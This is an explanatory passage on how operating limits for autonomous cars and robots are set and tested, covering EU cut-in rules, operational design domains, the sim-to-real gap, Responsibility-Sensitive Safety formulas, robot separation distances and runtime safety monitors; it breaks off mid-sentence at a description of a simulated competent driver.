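# Operating limits for autonomous vehicles and robots moved from scripted tests to open environments

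## Controllers, scripted tests and operating limits

An operating limit is a bound on what an autonomous machine may do, such as a top speed, a minimum distance from people and objects, or a restriction on the kinds of obstacle it may face and how they move. Manufacturers and regulators rely heavily on tests to set these limits for driverless cars, drones, off-road vehicles and small ground robots. Many of the tests are scripted, meaning that the tester fixes the layout, the actors and the timing in advance. The machines then operate in open environments such as city streets, farm tracks and car parks, where the tester controls neither the surfaces nor the people. A controller that passed every scripted test may encounter wet leaves, a toppled scooter or a child stepping out from behind a van. Engineers and regulators disagree about how much passing a scripted test shows about performance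 in open environments, and therefore about where to set the limits.

### From sensor readings to commands

The controller is the software that turns sensor readings into steering, speed and braking commands. Its two main designs are modular and end-to-end. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes the modular design as a chain. Perception picks out objects and road structure from the sensor data, localization estimates where the vehicle is and how it is moving, planning chooses a path or manoeuvre, and control converts that choice into steering, braking and acceleration. An end-to-end controller replaces part or all of the chain with a neural network trained to turn camera images into commands. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) gives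 Dave-2, from the chip maker NVIDIA, as an end-to-end example and Autoware as a modular one. When a test of a modular controller goes wrong, an engineer can check whether perception missed the obstacle or planning misjudged it, but a fully end-to-end network has no intermediate map to inspect.

Both designs run in a closed loop. Each command moves the machine, the movement changes what the sensors detect, and the new readings shape the next command. A controller that brakes two tenths of a second late receives different images from then on, so replaying a fixed recording cannot substitute for a closed-loop run.

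### A car cuts in

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, includes a test in which another car cuts in. The example below uses speeds and a gap chosen for easy arithmetic.

An automated car drives along a test track at 60 km/h. A second car, which may be a soft dummy on a moving platform, cuts in from the next lane at 30 km/h. The cut-in counts from the moment the second car is more than 30 cm inside the automated car's lane, and the numerical rule applies only if the second car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Suppose the front of the automated car is 10 metres from the rear of the second car at that moment, and the second car holds its speed.

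One measure of the danger here is time to collision, the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds. *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions*, a test protocol from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, uses the same definition. Dividing the gap of 10 metres by the closing speed of 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, gives a time to collision of 1.2 seconds.

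Required deceleration is the constant braking that would reduce the closing speed to zero just before contact. For closing speed $v$ and gap $d$, it equals $v^2/2d$, which here gives 8.33² ÷ 20 = 3.5 m/s² if the brakes act instantly. If they take a quarter of a second to act, the gap first shrinks by 2.1 metres and the required deceleration rises to 4.4 m/s².

Clearance is the smallest distance between the machine and an obstacle during a run, so the tester knows it only when the run ends. If the automated car brakes at 6 m/s² after that quarter-second delay, it travels 7.9 of the 10 metres before stopping, which leaves a clearance of 2.1 metres.

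The verdict depends on a threshold. The automated car must avoid the collision whenever the time to collision at the cut-in is above

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\beta$ is the hardest braking the rule assumes (6 m/s² for an ordinary car), $\rho$ is the time the system needs to start braking (0.1 s) and $\tau$ is the time the brakes need to reach full force (0.3 s). The first term is the braking distance, $v^2/2\beta$, divided by the closing speed. The last is a half because brakes that build up steadily lose about half the build-up time. At a closing speed of 30 km/h the threshold comes to 0.94 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 7.9 metres. It is 0.48 seconds at 10 km/h and 1.64 seconds at 60 km/h.

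With a gap of 10 metres, any contact counts as a failure. With a gap of 6 metres, the time to collision is 0.72 seconds and the car would have to brake at almost 9 m/s² once its brakes took effect, so the formula does not require it to avoid a collision. For buses and other vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the rule assumes gentler braking of 2.4 m/s², which raises the threshold to 1.9 seconds at the same closing speed. A bus that collided after the 10-metre cut-in would therefore fall outside the formula, although a car would fail.

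The three measures also don't always agree. If two cars are driving five metres apart at a steady 100 km/h, the gap isn't closing, so no time to collision can be calculated and the required deceleration is zero. Only the clearance indicates a risk. A safety failure is an outcome or conduct that counts against the claim that the controller is safe, and whether tailgating without a crash counts as one is disputed.

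### The operational design domain and the limits inside it

The cut-in thresholds apply in all weather. A car that can neither brake at 6 m/s² on snow nor steer clear would break the rule there, so its manufacturer has good reason to exclude snow from the system's operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of conditions the system was designed for, such as road type, weather, light, time of day and area. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, the manufacturer sets the boundaries and the vehicle has to detect them. When it reaches one, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² while doing so.

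An ODD describes the conditions a system can handle, which may differ from those it will meet. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that the international standard ISO 34503 has a separate term, the target operational domain, for the conditions a vehicle will have to work in. In an open environment, problems start when the target operational domain includes conditions outside the ODD.

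How an ODD treats unlisted conditions also matters. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which applies the idea to farm machines, describes two modes in OpenODD, an industry format for writing ODDs. A restrictive definition excludes anything it does not mention, while a permissive one includes it. If a field robot meets an irrigation hose lying across its row and the ODD has no entry for hoses, the robot is outside its ODD in the restrictive mode and should stop. In the permissive mode it is still within its ODD, though quite possibly no one has tested it with a hose. Testers use the ODD to decide which scenarios are worth running, as *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) explains, so an item missing from the ODD is likely to be missing from the tests too.

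Even a complete ODD records where a system may drive but not what it must be able to do there. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) try to fill this gap in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* with a list of 21 behavioural competencies for motorways, cities and freight hubs.

An operating limit is narrower than an ODD. It is a number or rule on speed, distance or obstacles that applies within the domain. For example, an ODD might include parking garages, and an operating limit might cap speed on their ramps at 10 km/h. The terms are used loosely, and some ODDs include a speed range. The clearest legal example of operating limits is in automated valet parking, where a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps such cars at 30 km/h and requires the manufacturer to specify a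 maximum speed suited to the site and its narrowness; a safety distance at which the car has to react to an object; and the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to.

Testers then check the declared values by putting the smallest relevant object in the car's path in up to eight places, including behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in the middle of a parking space. The car must stop, then drive on once they remove the object. Because the car drives slowly, the rule is stricter about collisions. There is no longer an exception based on the cut-in formula, and the car must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its direction of travel.

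### Which parts of a test are real

Testing usually starts in a computer and moves by steps towards the street. Each step swaps something simulated for something physical.

| Test | What is real | What is simulated or staged |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Vehicle, sensors, road and other actors |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software plus physical hardware, such as the onboard computer | Sensor input, vehicle motion, road and actors |
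| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The software and the whole moving vehicle | Some or all of what the sensors report |
| Mixed reality | Vehicle, sensors and surroundings | Selected obstacles or actors, added to the live sensor data |
| Closed track | Everything physical | Layout, timing and actors, often with dummies |
| Supervised use | Everything, including unscripted traffic | Nothing, but a human operator can take over |
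| Unsupervised use | Everything | Nothing, and no operator stands ready to take over |

Lambertenghi and colleagues built four of the set-ups in the table around one small car with a camera and a depth sensor, driving on indoor tracks. In the software-in-the-loop runs, a simulator supplied the images and carried out the commands, without the physical car. In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, the real car drove round the real track, but the controller received only rendered images. Motion-capture cameras measured the car's position 100 times a second and sent it to the simulator to keep the virtual car aligned with the real one. For mixed reality, the team laid a rendered obstacle over the live camera picture. For each pixel in the depth data, they kept the nearer of the real and virtual surfaces. The real-world runs used only the physical sensors.

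Laboratories use these labels loosely, and two rigs called "vehicle-in-the-loop" may have little else in common. In their 2026 review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore split every test into six parts (scenario, actors, perception, localization, actuation, and the onboard computer with its driving software) and recorded whether each part was real. They also caution that physical runs on a scale model do not by themselves show that a result carries over to a full-size vehicle, a limit that applies to their own small car.

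Manufacturers need simulation because showing by road driving alone that a system kills no more people than human drivers do would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, according to the same review, and a software update can require new evidence. European approval tests cannot consist of simulation alone. The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, with cut-ins on a track and junctions and roundabouts on public roads. According to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, a guidance document from the European Commission's research centre (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), the manufacturer provides evidence from several kinds of test, and the authority checks the coverage of that evidence and samples it, partly by running its own tests.

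A simulated run does not always end like the physical one, and the difference between the two is the sim-to-real gap. It can come from sensing, when a rendered image lacks the glare and noise of a real one, or from actuation, when real brakes and tyres respond differently from modelled ones. A simulated pass gives false confidence if the physical run fails, and a simulated failure is a false alarm if the physical run passes.

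In the cut-in, a small error in the simulated brakes can hide a collision. If the gap is shortened to 8.5 metres and the simulated brakes reach full force in 0.3 seconds, the simulated car stops closing on the car in front with about 60 cm to spare. If the real brakes need 0.6 seconds, the real car needs 9.1 metres and hits the car in front. Such false confidence puts people at risk. A false alarm leads engineers to look for a fault that exists only in the simulator, and it could also leave a machine with a tighter limit than it needs.

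To find such cases, testers run paired trials, comparing a simulated run with a field trial (a run of the real machine) under the same conditions. A single pair is weak evidence, because some simulators give different results when the same run is repeated.

### Where limits should come from

People hold three competing views on how to set operating limits. The first is that engineers should calculate them from braking, reaction time and sensing range, so that the machine can always stop in time. The second is that the limits should follow from tests that a competent human driver would pass. The third is that operators should start with tight limits and widen them gradually as the machine's service record grows.

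Existing law borrows from all of them. The European cut-in rule is a calculation, but under the same regulation manufacturers are also to draw on data about careful human drivers and report on performance in service. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved global rules under which an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and then keep monitoring their vehicles on the road. The drafters put more weight on audited safety management, a documented safety argument and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). One of the texts, UN Regulation 185, is still pending.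 The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

The three camps disagree on four questions. The first is whether unsafe conduct without a collision is a safety failure. Anyone who relies on the service record has a strong reason to count near misses, since serious crashes are too rare to learn from quickly. The second is whether passing scripted tests predicts behaviour in untested conditions, an assumption the competent-driver view relies on. The third is whether simulated and physical trials agree on which runs fail. All three camps use simulators, so a mismatch would weaken part of each camp's case. The fourth is how to get numbers for speed, distance and obstacles from paired trials. Even a calculated limit needs measured values for braking and sensing range, and a braking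 figure from a dry track may be wrong on wet leaves.

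## The view that limits should be calculated from braking, reaction time and sensing range

Supporters of calculated limits argue that if engineers know how quickly a machine reacts, how hard it brakes and how far its sensors reach, they can work out the highest speed at which it can still stop in time. They don't have to predict what the obstacle will be, so the limit should hold for a toppled scooter as well as for a dummy on a test track.

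The best-known version for road vehicles comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for what distance a car must keep and what it must do when the distance gets too short. They prove that there are no collisions if all road users follow the rules and none of them brakes or accelerates harder than the rules assume.

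They first argue that other kinds of evidence can establish little. They take the fatal accident rate of human drivers in the United States as one per million hours of driving. At 30 miles an hour, a test fleet would have to cover more than 30 million miles to show that it matches that rate, and about 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times better, the standard they expect society to demand. Even a clean record over that distance is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that fails on average once in N hours has at least a 13% chance of driving N hours without failing, and about a 37% chance for large N. The miles also have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

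Proponents of this view also criticise simulators and scripted tests. A simulator that predicts the accident rate of one version of the driving software may fail on the next if the new version makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and nobody modelled their confusion. A developer can tune a car to a list of scenarios, in which case passing them is poor evidence of how the car will handle anything else. A rule about distance, by contrast, applies at every moment of every drive. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the theory, describes RSS more as a way to break safety down into concrete, checkable conditions than as a method of driving.

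### Danger and the proper response

RSS takes its idea of failure from tort law, where people owe each other a duty to take reasonable care in any act that could do harm. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with traffic on every side, cannot guarantee that no one will hit it, and the only way to avoid ever being in that position is not to drive. RSS therefore requires a car never to cause an accident and to make up for other people's mistakes where it reasonably can, but not to avoid every accident.

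Two cars are in a dangerous situation when the gap between them is too short both lengthwise and sideways. Each must then make a "proper response", which depends on how the danger arose. If they were already in the same lane and the lengthwise gap shrank, the rear car has to brake. If they were side by side and the sideways gap shrank, a car drifting towards the other has to stop drifting. On this view, a safety failure is a dangerous situation in which a car doesn't make its proper response, whether or not a crash follows.

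RSS settles some cases that other measures miss. When two cars drive five metres apart at a steady 100 km/h, RSS requires about 69 metres between them with the parameter values in the worked example below, so the rear car fails unless it brakes to open the gap. When another car cuts in 10 metres ahead of an automated car, the car that cuts in fails, because its sideways move created the danger. The automated car still has to brake or steer away if it can do so without causing a second accident.

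The proof works by induction. A car starts safe because it never pulls away into a dangerous situation. Every later danger begins when the gap is just long enough, and a proper response from that moment avoids a collision. The danger ends with either a safe gap or a standstill, and the same argument applies to the next danger. A car with many neighbours can calculate its response to each one separately and follow the strictest. Where routes of different shapes cross, as at junctions and roundabouts, these responses can conflict, so RSS adds rules about right of way.

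### The following distance

The formula for the gap comes from a bad but plausible sequence of events. The front car, travelling at $v_f$, suddenly brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car, travelling at $v_r$, accelerates at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ for a response time $\rho$ before it reacts. It then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, the gentlest braking the rules permit.

During the response time the rear car covers $v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2$, and its speed rises to $v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}}$. Braking from that speed takes the square of the speed divided by $2a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The front car meanwhile travels $v_f^2/2a_{\text{max,brake}}$ before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference:

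$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Comparing where the cars start and where they stop is enough, because the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Once the front car is slower, it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped.

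Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The four terms are 10, 0.25, 55.1 and 25 metres. Adding the first three and subtracting the last gives a required gap of 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving. The table gives the required gap for other inputs.

| Change to the example | Required gap |
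|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 65.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 2 m/s² | 95.5 m |
| Both cars brake half as hard (2 and 4 m/s²) | 70.5 m |

The rear car's own braking matters most here, and it depends on tyres, brakes and the road surface.

### The top speed for a given sensing range

A fallen branch has no braking distance to subtract. The machine has to stop within the distance it can see, less whatever margin the engineer wants to keep. Call that usable distance $D$, the machine's speed $v$ and its braking $b$. It travels $v\rho$ while reacting and $v^2/2b$ while braking, so the top speed is the one at which the two add up to $D$. If the obstacle approaches at speed $u$, it keeps coming for the whole of the reaction and braking time, which uses up a further $u(\rho + v/b)$. Solving for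 $v$ gives

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{u^2 + b^2\rho^2 + 2bD} - b\rho - u$$

With a sensing range of 20 metres and a margin of 2 metres, $D$ is 18 metres. If the response time is 0.5 seconds and braking is 4 m/s², the speed limit towards a stationary obstacle is about 10.2 m/s (37 km/h). The machine travels 5.1 metres before it starts braking and 12.9 metres while braking. On a surface that allows only 2 m/s², the limit falls to about 7.5 m/s. With braking of 4 m/s² and a pedestrian walking towards the machine at 1.5 m/s, the limit is about 8.8 m/s.

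The same equation can be used to find the fastest approaching obstacle that a vehicle can allow for at a chosen speed. At 8 m/s, the obstacle can approach at up to 2.4 m/s, which covers people walking but not everyone who runs. The equation also shows why RSS includes a rule about taking care where visibility is poor. If a parked van 8 metres ahead hides the pavement, a person could step out there, and the usable distance shrinks to 6 metres. The vehicle's limit is then 5.2 m/s, or 19 km/h, even if that person stands still once in view.

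### What to assume about other people

Both formulas need figures for how other road users behave. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineers' professional association IEEE, specifies which assumptions a safety model has to make about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. IEEE's overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022) defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several common situations, like following a car or approaching a junction with a blocked view, the standard lists the quantities to bound, such as the front car's braking or a pedestrian's speed.

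The bounds appear only as symbols, and someone else has to choose their values. German regulation has set one of them by letting an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using that value would raise the gap in the example from 40.4 to 45.4 metres.

Pedestrians are harder to plan for because their reported speeds vary widely. IEEE's review of earlier studies found average speeds of about 1.5 m/s at one kind of crossing and a maximum of 4.6 m/s among jaywalkers in one study. Another group of studies gave a maximum of 12.4 m/s, roughly the peak speed of a world-record sprinter. For a person moving straight toward the machine in the example above, these three speeds give limits of 8.8, 6.4 and 3.0 m/s. The physics is the same in each case, so the threefold difference comes entirely from the choice of which pedestrians to plan for.

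Traffic recordings can inform that judgment. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the standard's method to recorded traffic and extracted numerical bounds. But such bounds describe only the places and times recorded. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that the standard does not specify how they should change with the ODD. IEEE has since published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on choosing and validating the values.

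If each manufacturer chooses its own values, a car may follow another too closely. A car designed on the assumption that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² might keep a gap of 40.4 metres. If that vehicle braked at 10 m/s², the gap would be five metres too short in the worst case. According to Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, IEEE 2846 does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe with each other. They class RSS as a behavioural contract, a set of duties that protects everyone only if everyone meets them.

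Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, so that all cars share the same assumptions, and should choose levels that let traffic flow. A car that assumed unlimited braking ahead would have to leave enough distance to stop as if every moving car were stationary. The researchers accept that if someone brakes harder than the agreed figure, the proof no longer applies and there may be an accident, but they hold that the car behind has met its duty.

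### The same calculation beside an industrial robot

Robot arms that work next to people already use limits of this kind. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for shared workspaces, includes a mode called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must keep a protective separation distance $S_p$ from the nearest person. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give its terms:

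$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ allows for the person's movement, $S_r$ for the robot's movement while it reacts, and $S_s$ for its movement while it stops. The intrusion distance $C$ is how far a hand or body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. The last two terms are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. If no sensor measures the person's speed, the calculation uses 1.6 m/s when the person is more than half a metre from the robot and 2.0 m/s when they are closer.

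*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates the separation needed between a person and a commercial arm, the UR10e, with a top speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 100 milliseconds. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 166 millimetres in those 104 milliseconds. The robot travels 20 millimetres while reacting and 50 while stopping, which brings the total to 236 millimetres before any allowance for the sensor that tracks the person. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) instead calculates the arm's maximum allowed speed from the current separation, using the same kinds of input as the stopping formula above.

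Factories can also choose a mode that allows a robot arm to touch a person, provided that the energy passed to the person stays below a threshold for that part of the body. On the road, by contrast, RSS aims to rule out every collision that the car could cause.

Cutting the power is the standard emergency stop for a machine, but a walking humanoid falls over without power. Its software must keep it balanced while it halts, and halting in mid-step takes longer because the robot must put its foot down first. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied a small humanoid at Siemens. The mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, and the whole chain from sensor to standstill took up to about 1.1 seconds. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 1.8 metres in that time. The team treats its separation distance as a bounded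 estimate and does not certify it, because nobody has established how often the balancing software fails.

The revised standard for factory robots, ISO 10218, absorbs ISO/TS 15066, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. According to ISO (2025), the standard's second part does not cover the hazards of robots moving on mobile platforms or of places where the public has access. The designer of a pavement delivery robot can borrow the formula, but has to justify the numbers without that standard.

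### Enforcing the limit while the machine runs

A limit works only if the controller stays within it, and a neural network may not do so when the sensor data are unlike anything in its training. The Simplex architecture, an older idea from control engineering, pairs the high-performance controller with a much simpler one, and a monitor switches between them based on the state of the machine. Engineers can then treat the network as untrustworthy and concentrate on making the monitor and the simple controller reliable.

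RSS fits this design well. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the monitor checks the RSS distance. When the gap becomes too short, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. The main controller regains control only when the gap exceeds the safe distance by a margin.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, first tried this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep upright. They estimated the set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller could recover the pole, and the monitor switched as soon as the pendulum left that set. After a hard push, the neural network was losing control, and the simple controller recovered the pole.

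They then built the architecture into a four-wheeled rover that drove itself along a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long with two bends. A lidar, which uses laser pulses, measured the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and at 45 degrees to each side ten times a second. Three nested zones surrounded the rover. The simple controller capped the speed at 1.5 m/s when an obstacle was in the outermost zone and at 1 m/s when one was in the middle zone. An obstacle in the innermost zone triggered a stop, which a person had to acknowledge before the network could drive again.

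In one test the team sent the rover straight at an obstacle at nearly its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the zones slowed and stopped it before it hit. In another they threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the stop command came within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle. To imitate a cyberattack, they doubled the network's speed commands, raising the maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The caps then took effect in the bends and briefly on the straight, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

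These runs are good evidence that the override works on a physical machine, but weaker evidence for the speed caps and zone sizes. The team found the two speed caps by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor, so a different floor would need new tests. They made the side zones smaller than the front one to avoid needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's limit of 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. Sample runs in one corridor aren't enough to estimate how often zones of that size would fail.

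In *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator*, Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025) gave one-tenth-scale cars a similar filter. The filter leaves the controller's speed command unchanged while the nearest pedestrian or red light in the simulated street is more than 15 metres away. It substitutes a lower speed at closer range and commands a stop inside an inner threshold.

### Noticing that the conditions have changed

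Every calculated limit assumes certain conditions, so the machine must be able to detect when they no longer hold. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides this into claims that a manufacturer has to support separately. The vehicle must classify each condition correctly, such as how heavily it is snowing. It must compare the result with its operational design domain (ODD) and detect when it has left that domain. It must then perform a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition. If heavy snow is outside the ODD, a car that classifies it as light snow can keep driving even when the other steps work correctly.

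Some monitors check measured quantities, such as speed, location or weather, against the declared bounds. Others use out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether incoming data resemble the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for Europe. The sign is outside both the ODD and the training data, but the two boundaries don't always coincide. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) attributes the mismatch to the fact that developers often use machine learning because nobody could write down the full range of conditions. If an ODD includes city streets in rain, a street covered in wet leaves may pass every check on weather and location even though the training data included no such street.

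Stopping is only one possible reaction. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research in which a vehicle nearing the edge of its ODD keeps driving in a reduced mode. It also describes other work showing that when and how a vehicle makes an emergency stop affects how safely the stop ends.

Ding and colleagues physically tested such a detector on a simple condition, whether the radio link is live. They cut their humanoid's link in four different ways, three times each. Every time, a timer detected the loss and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes in twelve trials are encouraging, but a system that failed one time in five would still succeed in all twelve about 7% of the time.

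Weather and road surface are much harder to classify. In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text together, label the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting from a car's front camera. The system converted these labels into estimates of grip and visibility, then used them to recalculate RSS-based limits on braking, steering and following distance. In the driving simulator CARLA, the car completed every trial and did better than a conventional controller. However, the surface label could only be dry, wet or snow. The researchers based these categories on what CARLA could display and had to add the snow themselves, so we can't infer from the result how the system would handle black ice or leaves. The model also takes a new reading only every two seconds, and a car at 20 m/s travels 40 metres in that time.

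The most important evidence is how often, on real roads, a detector fails to notice that the vehicle has left its operating limits. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests that manufacturers track this rate in service, for instance as the share of snowfalls that the vehicle fails to recognise. Until they publish such rates, it will be unclear how much a lower speed limit for snow protects people.

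### When the inputs are wrong

Critics of calculated limits object that a proof can make a guess seem certain, though they rarely dispute the algebra. The limit of 10.2 m/s for the machine that sees 20 metres ahead depends on it braking at 4 m/s². On a surface that allows only 2 m/s², it needs 31 metres to stop from that speed, and it hits an obstacle at the edge of its sensing range at 6.6 m/s (24 km/h). Braking also competes with steering for the same grip, as Yang and colleagues stress. If the tyres can deliver 4 m/s² in total and a bend uses 2.4 m/s², only 3.2 m/s² remains for braking. A braking figure from a simulator can also be wrong.

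RSS's supporters can reply that its assumptions are visible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected different parameter values for wet roads, ice and snow. An investigator who finds that a car braked at 2 m/s² when the calculation used 4 m/s² knows which number to correct, and field trials can supply a better one. A neural network that has learned from examples how much distance to keep has no such number to correct. Visible assumptions therefore make it easier to learn from failures, but they don't protect the person in front of the car the first time a value is wrong.

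Failure to detect the obstacle is a more serious problem, since the machine then can't brake for it. If the machine in the example detects the obstacle at 12 metres instead of 20, it hits the obstacle at 6.9 m/s, even on a dry road. The RSS proof covers planning and assumes the sensed positions are correct. IEEE 2846 also leaves out errors of perception, as well as errors of prediction, and does not guarantee overall safety, according to IEEE's *WG*, a page by the standard's working group.

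Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately and want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object. If each subsystem rarely misses an object and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same object far less often. Engineers can then test each subsystem on recorded data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that this would require about 100,000 hours of recordings, compared with the billion hours of driving that a purely statistical proof would take.

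The saving depends on the sensors missing objects independently. Yang and colleagues point out that rain, fog and snow weaken the signals that cameras, lidar and radar rely on. Two sensors that fail independently on a clear day may therefore fail together in a snowstorm, when the road is also slippery. In any weather, both sensors would miss an object that neither one's software was built to recognise.

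### Fixed or recalculated

Supporters of calculation disagree about whether engineers should calculate a limit once, for the worst conditions in the ODD, or the machine should recalculate it as conditions change.

A fixed limit, like the top speed declared under the European valet-parking rules, is easy to audit, but no single value suits every surface, a point for which Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Koopman and co-authors. Settings cautious enough for ice make a car uselessly slow on dry asphalt, and settings for dry asphalt are dangerous on ice. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) compares three controllers. The one with no safety limit drove fast but was unsafe on wet and icy roads. The one with a fixed worst-case limit was safe but slow everywhere. The third estimated grip as it drove, and it went faster than the fixed-limit controller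 while staying safe.

Factories have the same choice. Many enclose a robot's workspace with a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when someone breaks one. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that track the person continuously, so the robot can keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away. In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the robot runs at full speed while the person is in a green zone, slows down when the person enters a yellow one and stops when the person reaches a red one. Bricher and Müller adjusted an arm's speed to its distance from the nearest part of the person's body, which cut the time per task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They call this a feasibility study, and they left the stopping term out of their separation distance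 calculation because their robot slows to a speed at which contact should be harmless.

Recalculating limits allows higher speeds but relies more on the sensors. If the machine mistakes a wet road for a dry one, it loosens the limit, and the guarantee based on that limit no longer holds. Estimates based on wheel slip describe only the surface already under the wheels, so they come too late for a car approaching an icy bridge. A camera-based system can identify surfaces further ahead, but only those it has been trained to recognize.

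The machine's default speed is important because its classifier may not recognise the surface. The machine could start at 10.2 m/s and slow down when it detects a slippery surface, or start at 7.5 m/s and speed up only when it detects a dry one. Both approaches produce the same behaviour on surfaces the classifier can identify. On a path covered in leaves, for which the classifier has no label, a machine using the first approach could stay at 10.2 m/s, while one using the second would stay at 7.5 m/s.

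## The view that limits should follow from tests a competent driver would pass

Even a calculated speed limit depends on which pedestrians someone chose to plan for. Regulators have mostly settled such questions by comparing the machine with a person. In their view, an automated car fails if it has a foreseeable collision that a competent, careful driver would have prevented, and it may operate where it passes tests based on that standard.

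Comparing a machine with a competent driver holds it to roughly the standard the law already sets for people, so nobody has to defend a target of zero collisions. The comparison also works for any design, because an examiner can judge what the car does without knowing whether a neural network or a set of rules controls it. But someone has to specify how a competent driver reacts, in enough detail to decide individual cases.

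*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for automated lane keeping. It covers cars that drive themselves on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, while a driver stays available to take over. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it must avoid any other collision that it can safely avoid. A car can also break the rules without colliding. At 60 km/h it must normally stay at least 26.7 metres, or 1.6 seconds, behind the vehicle in front. (RSS, with the parameter values used earlier, would require about 30 metres.) When it changes lanes, it must not normally force an approaching car to brake harder than 3 m/s².

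### The driver in the regulation

An annex to the regulation describes two simulated drivers that authorities may use as guidance when judging which collisions are preventable. The simulations cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves away and reveals something slower, or the car ahead brakes suddenly.

In a cut-in, the first simulated driver goes through these steps:

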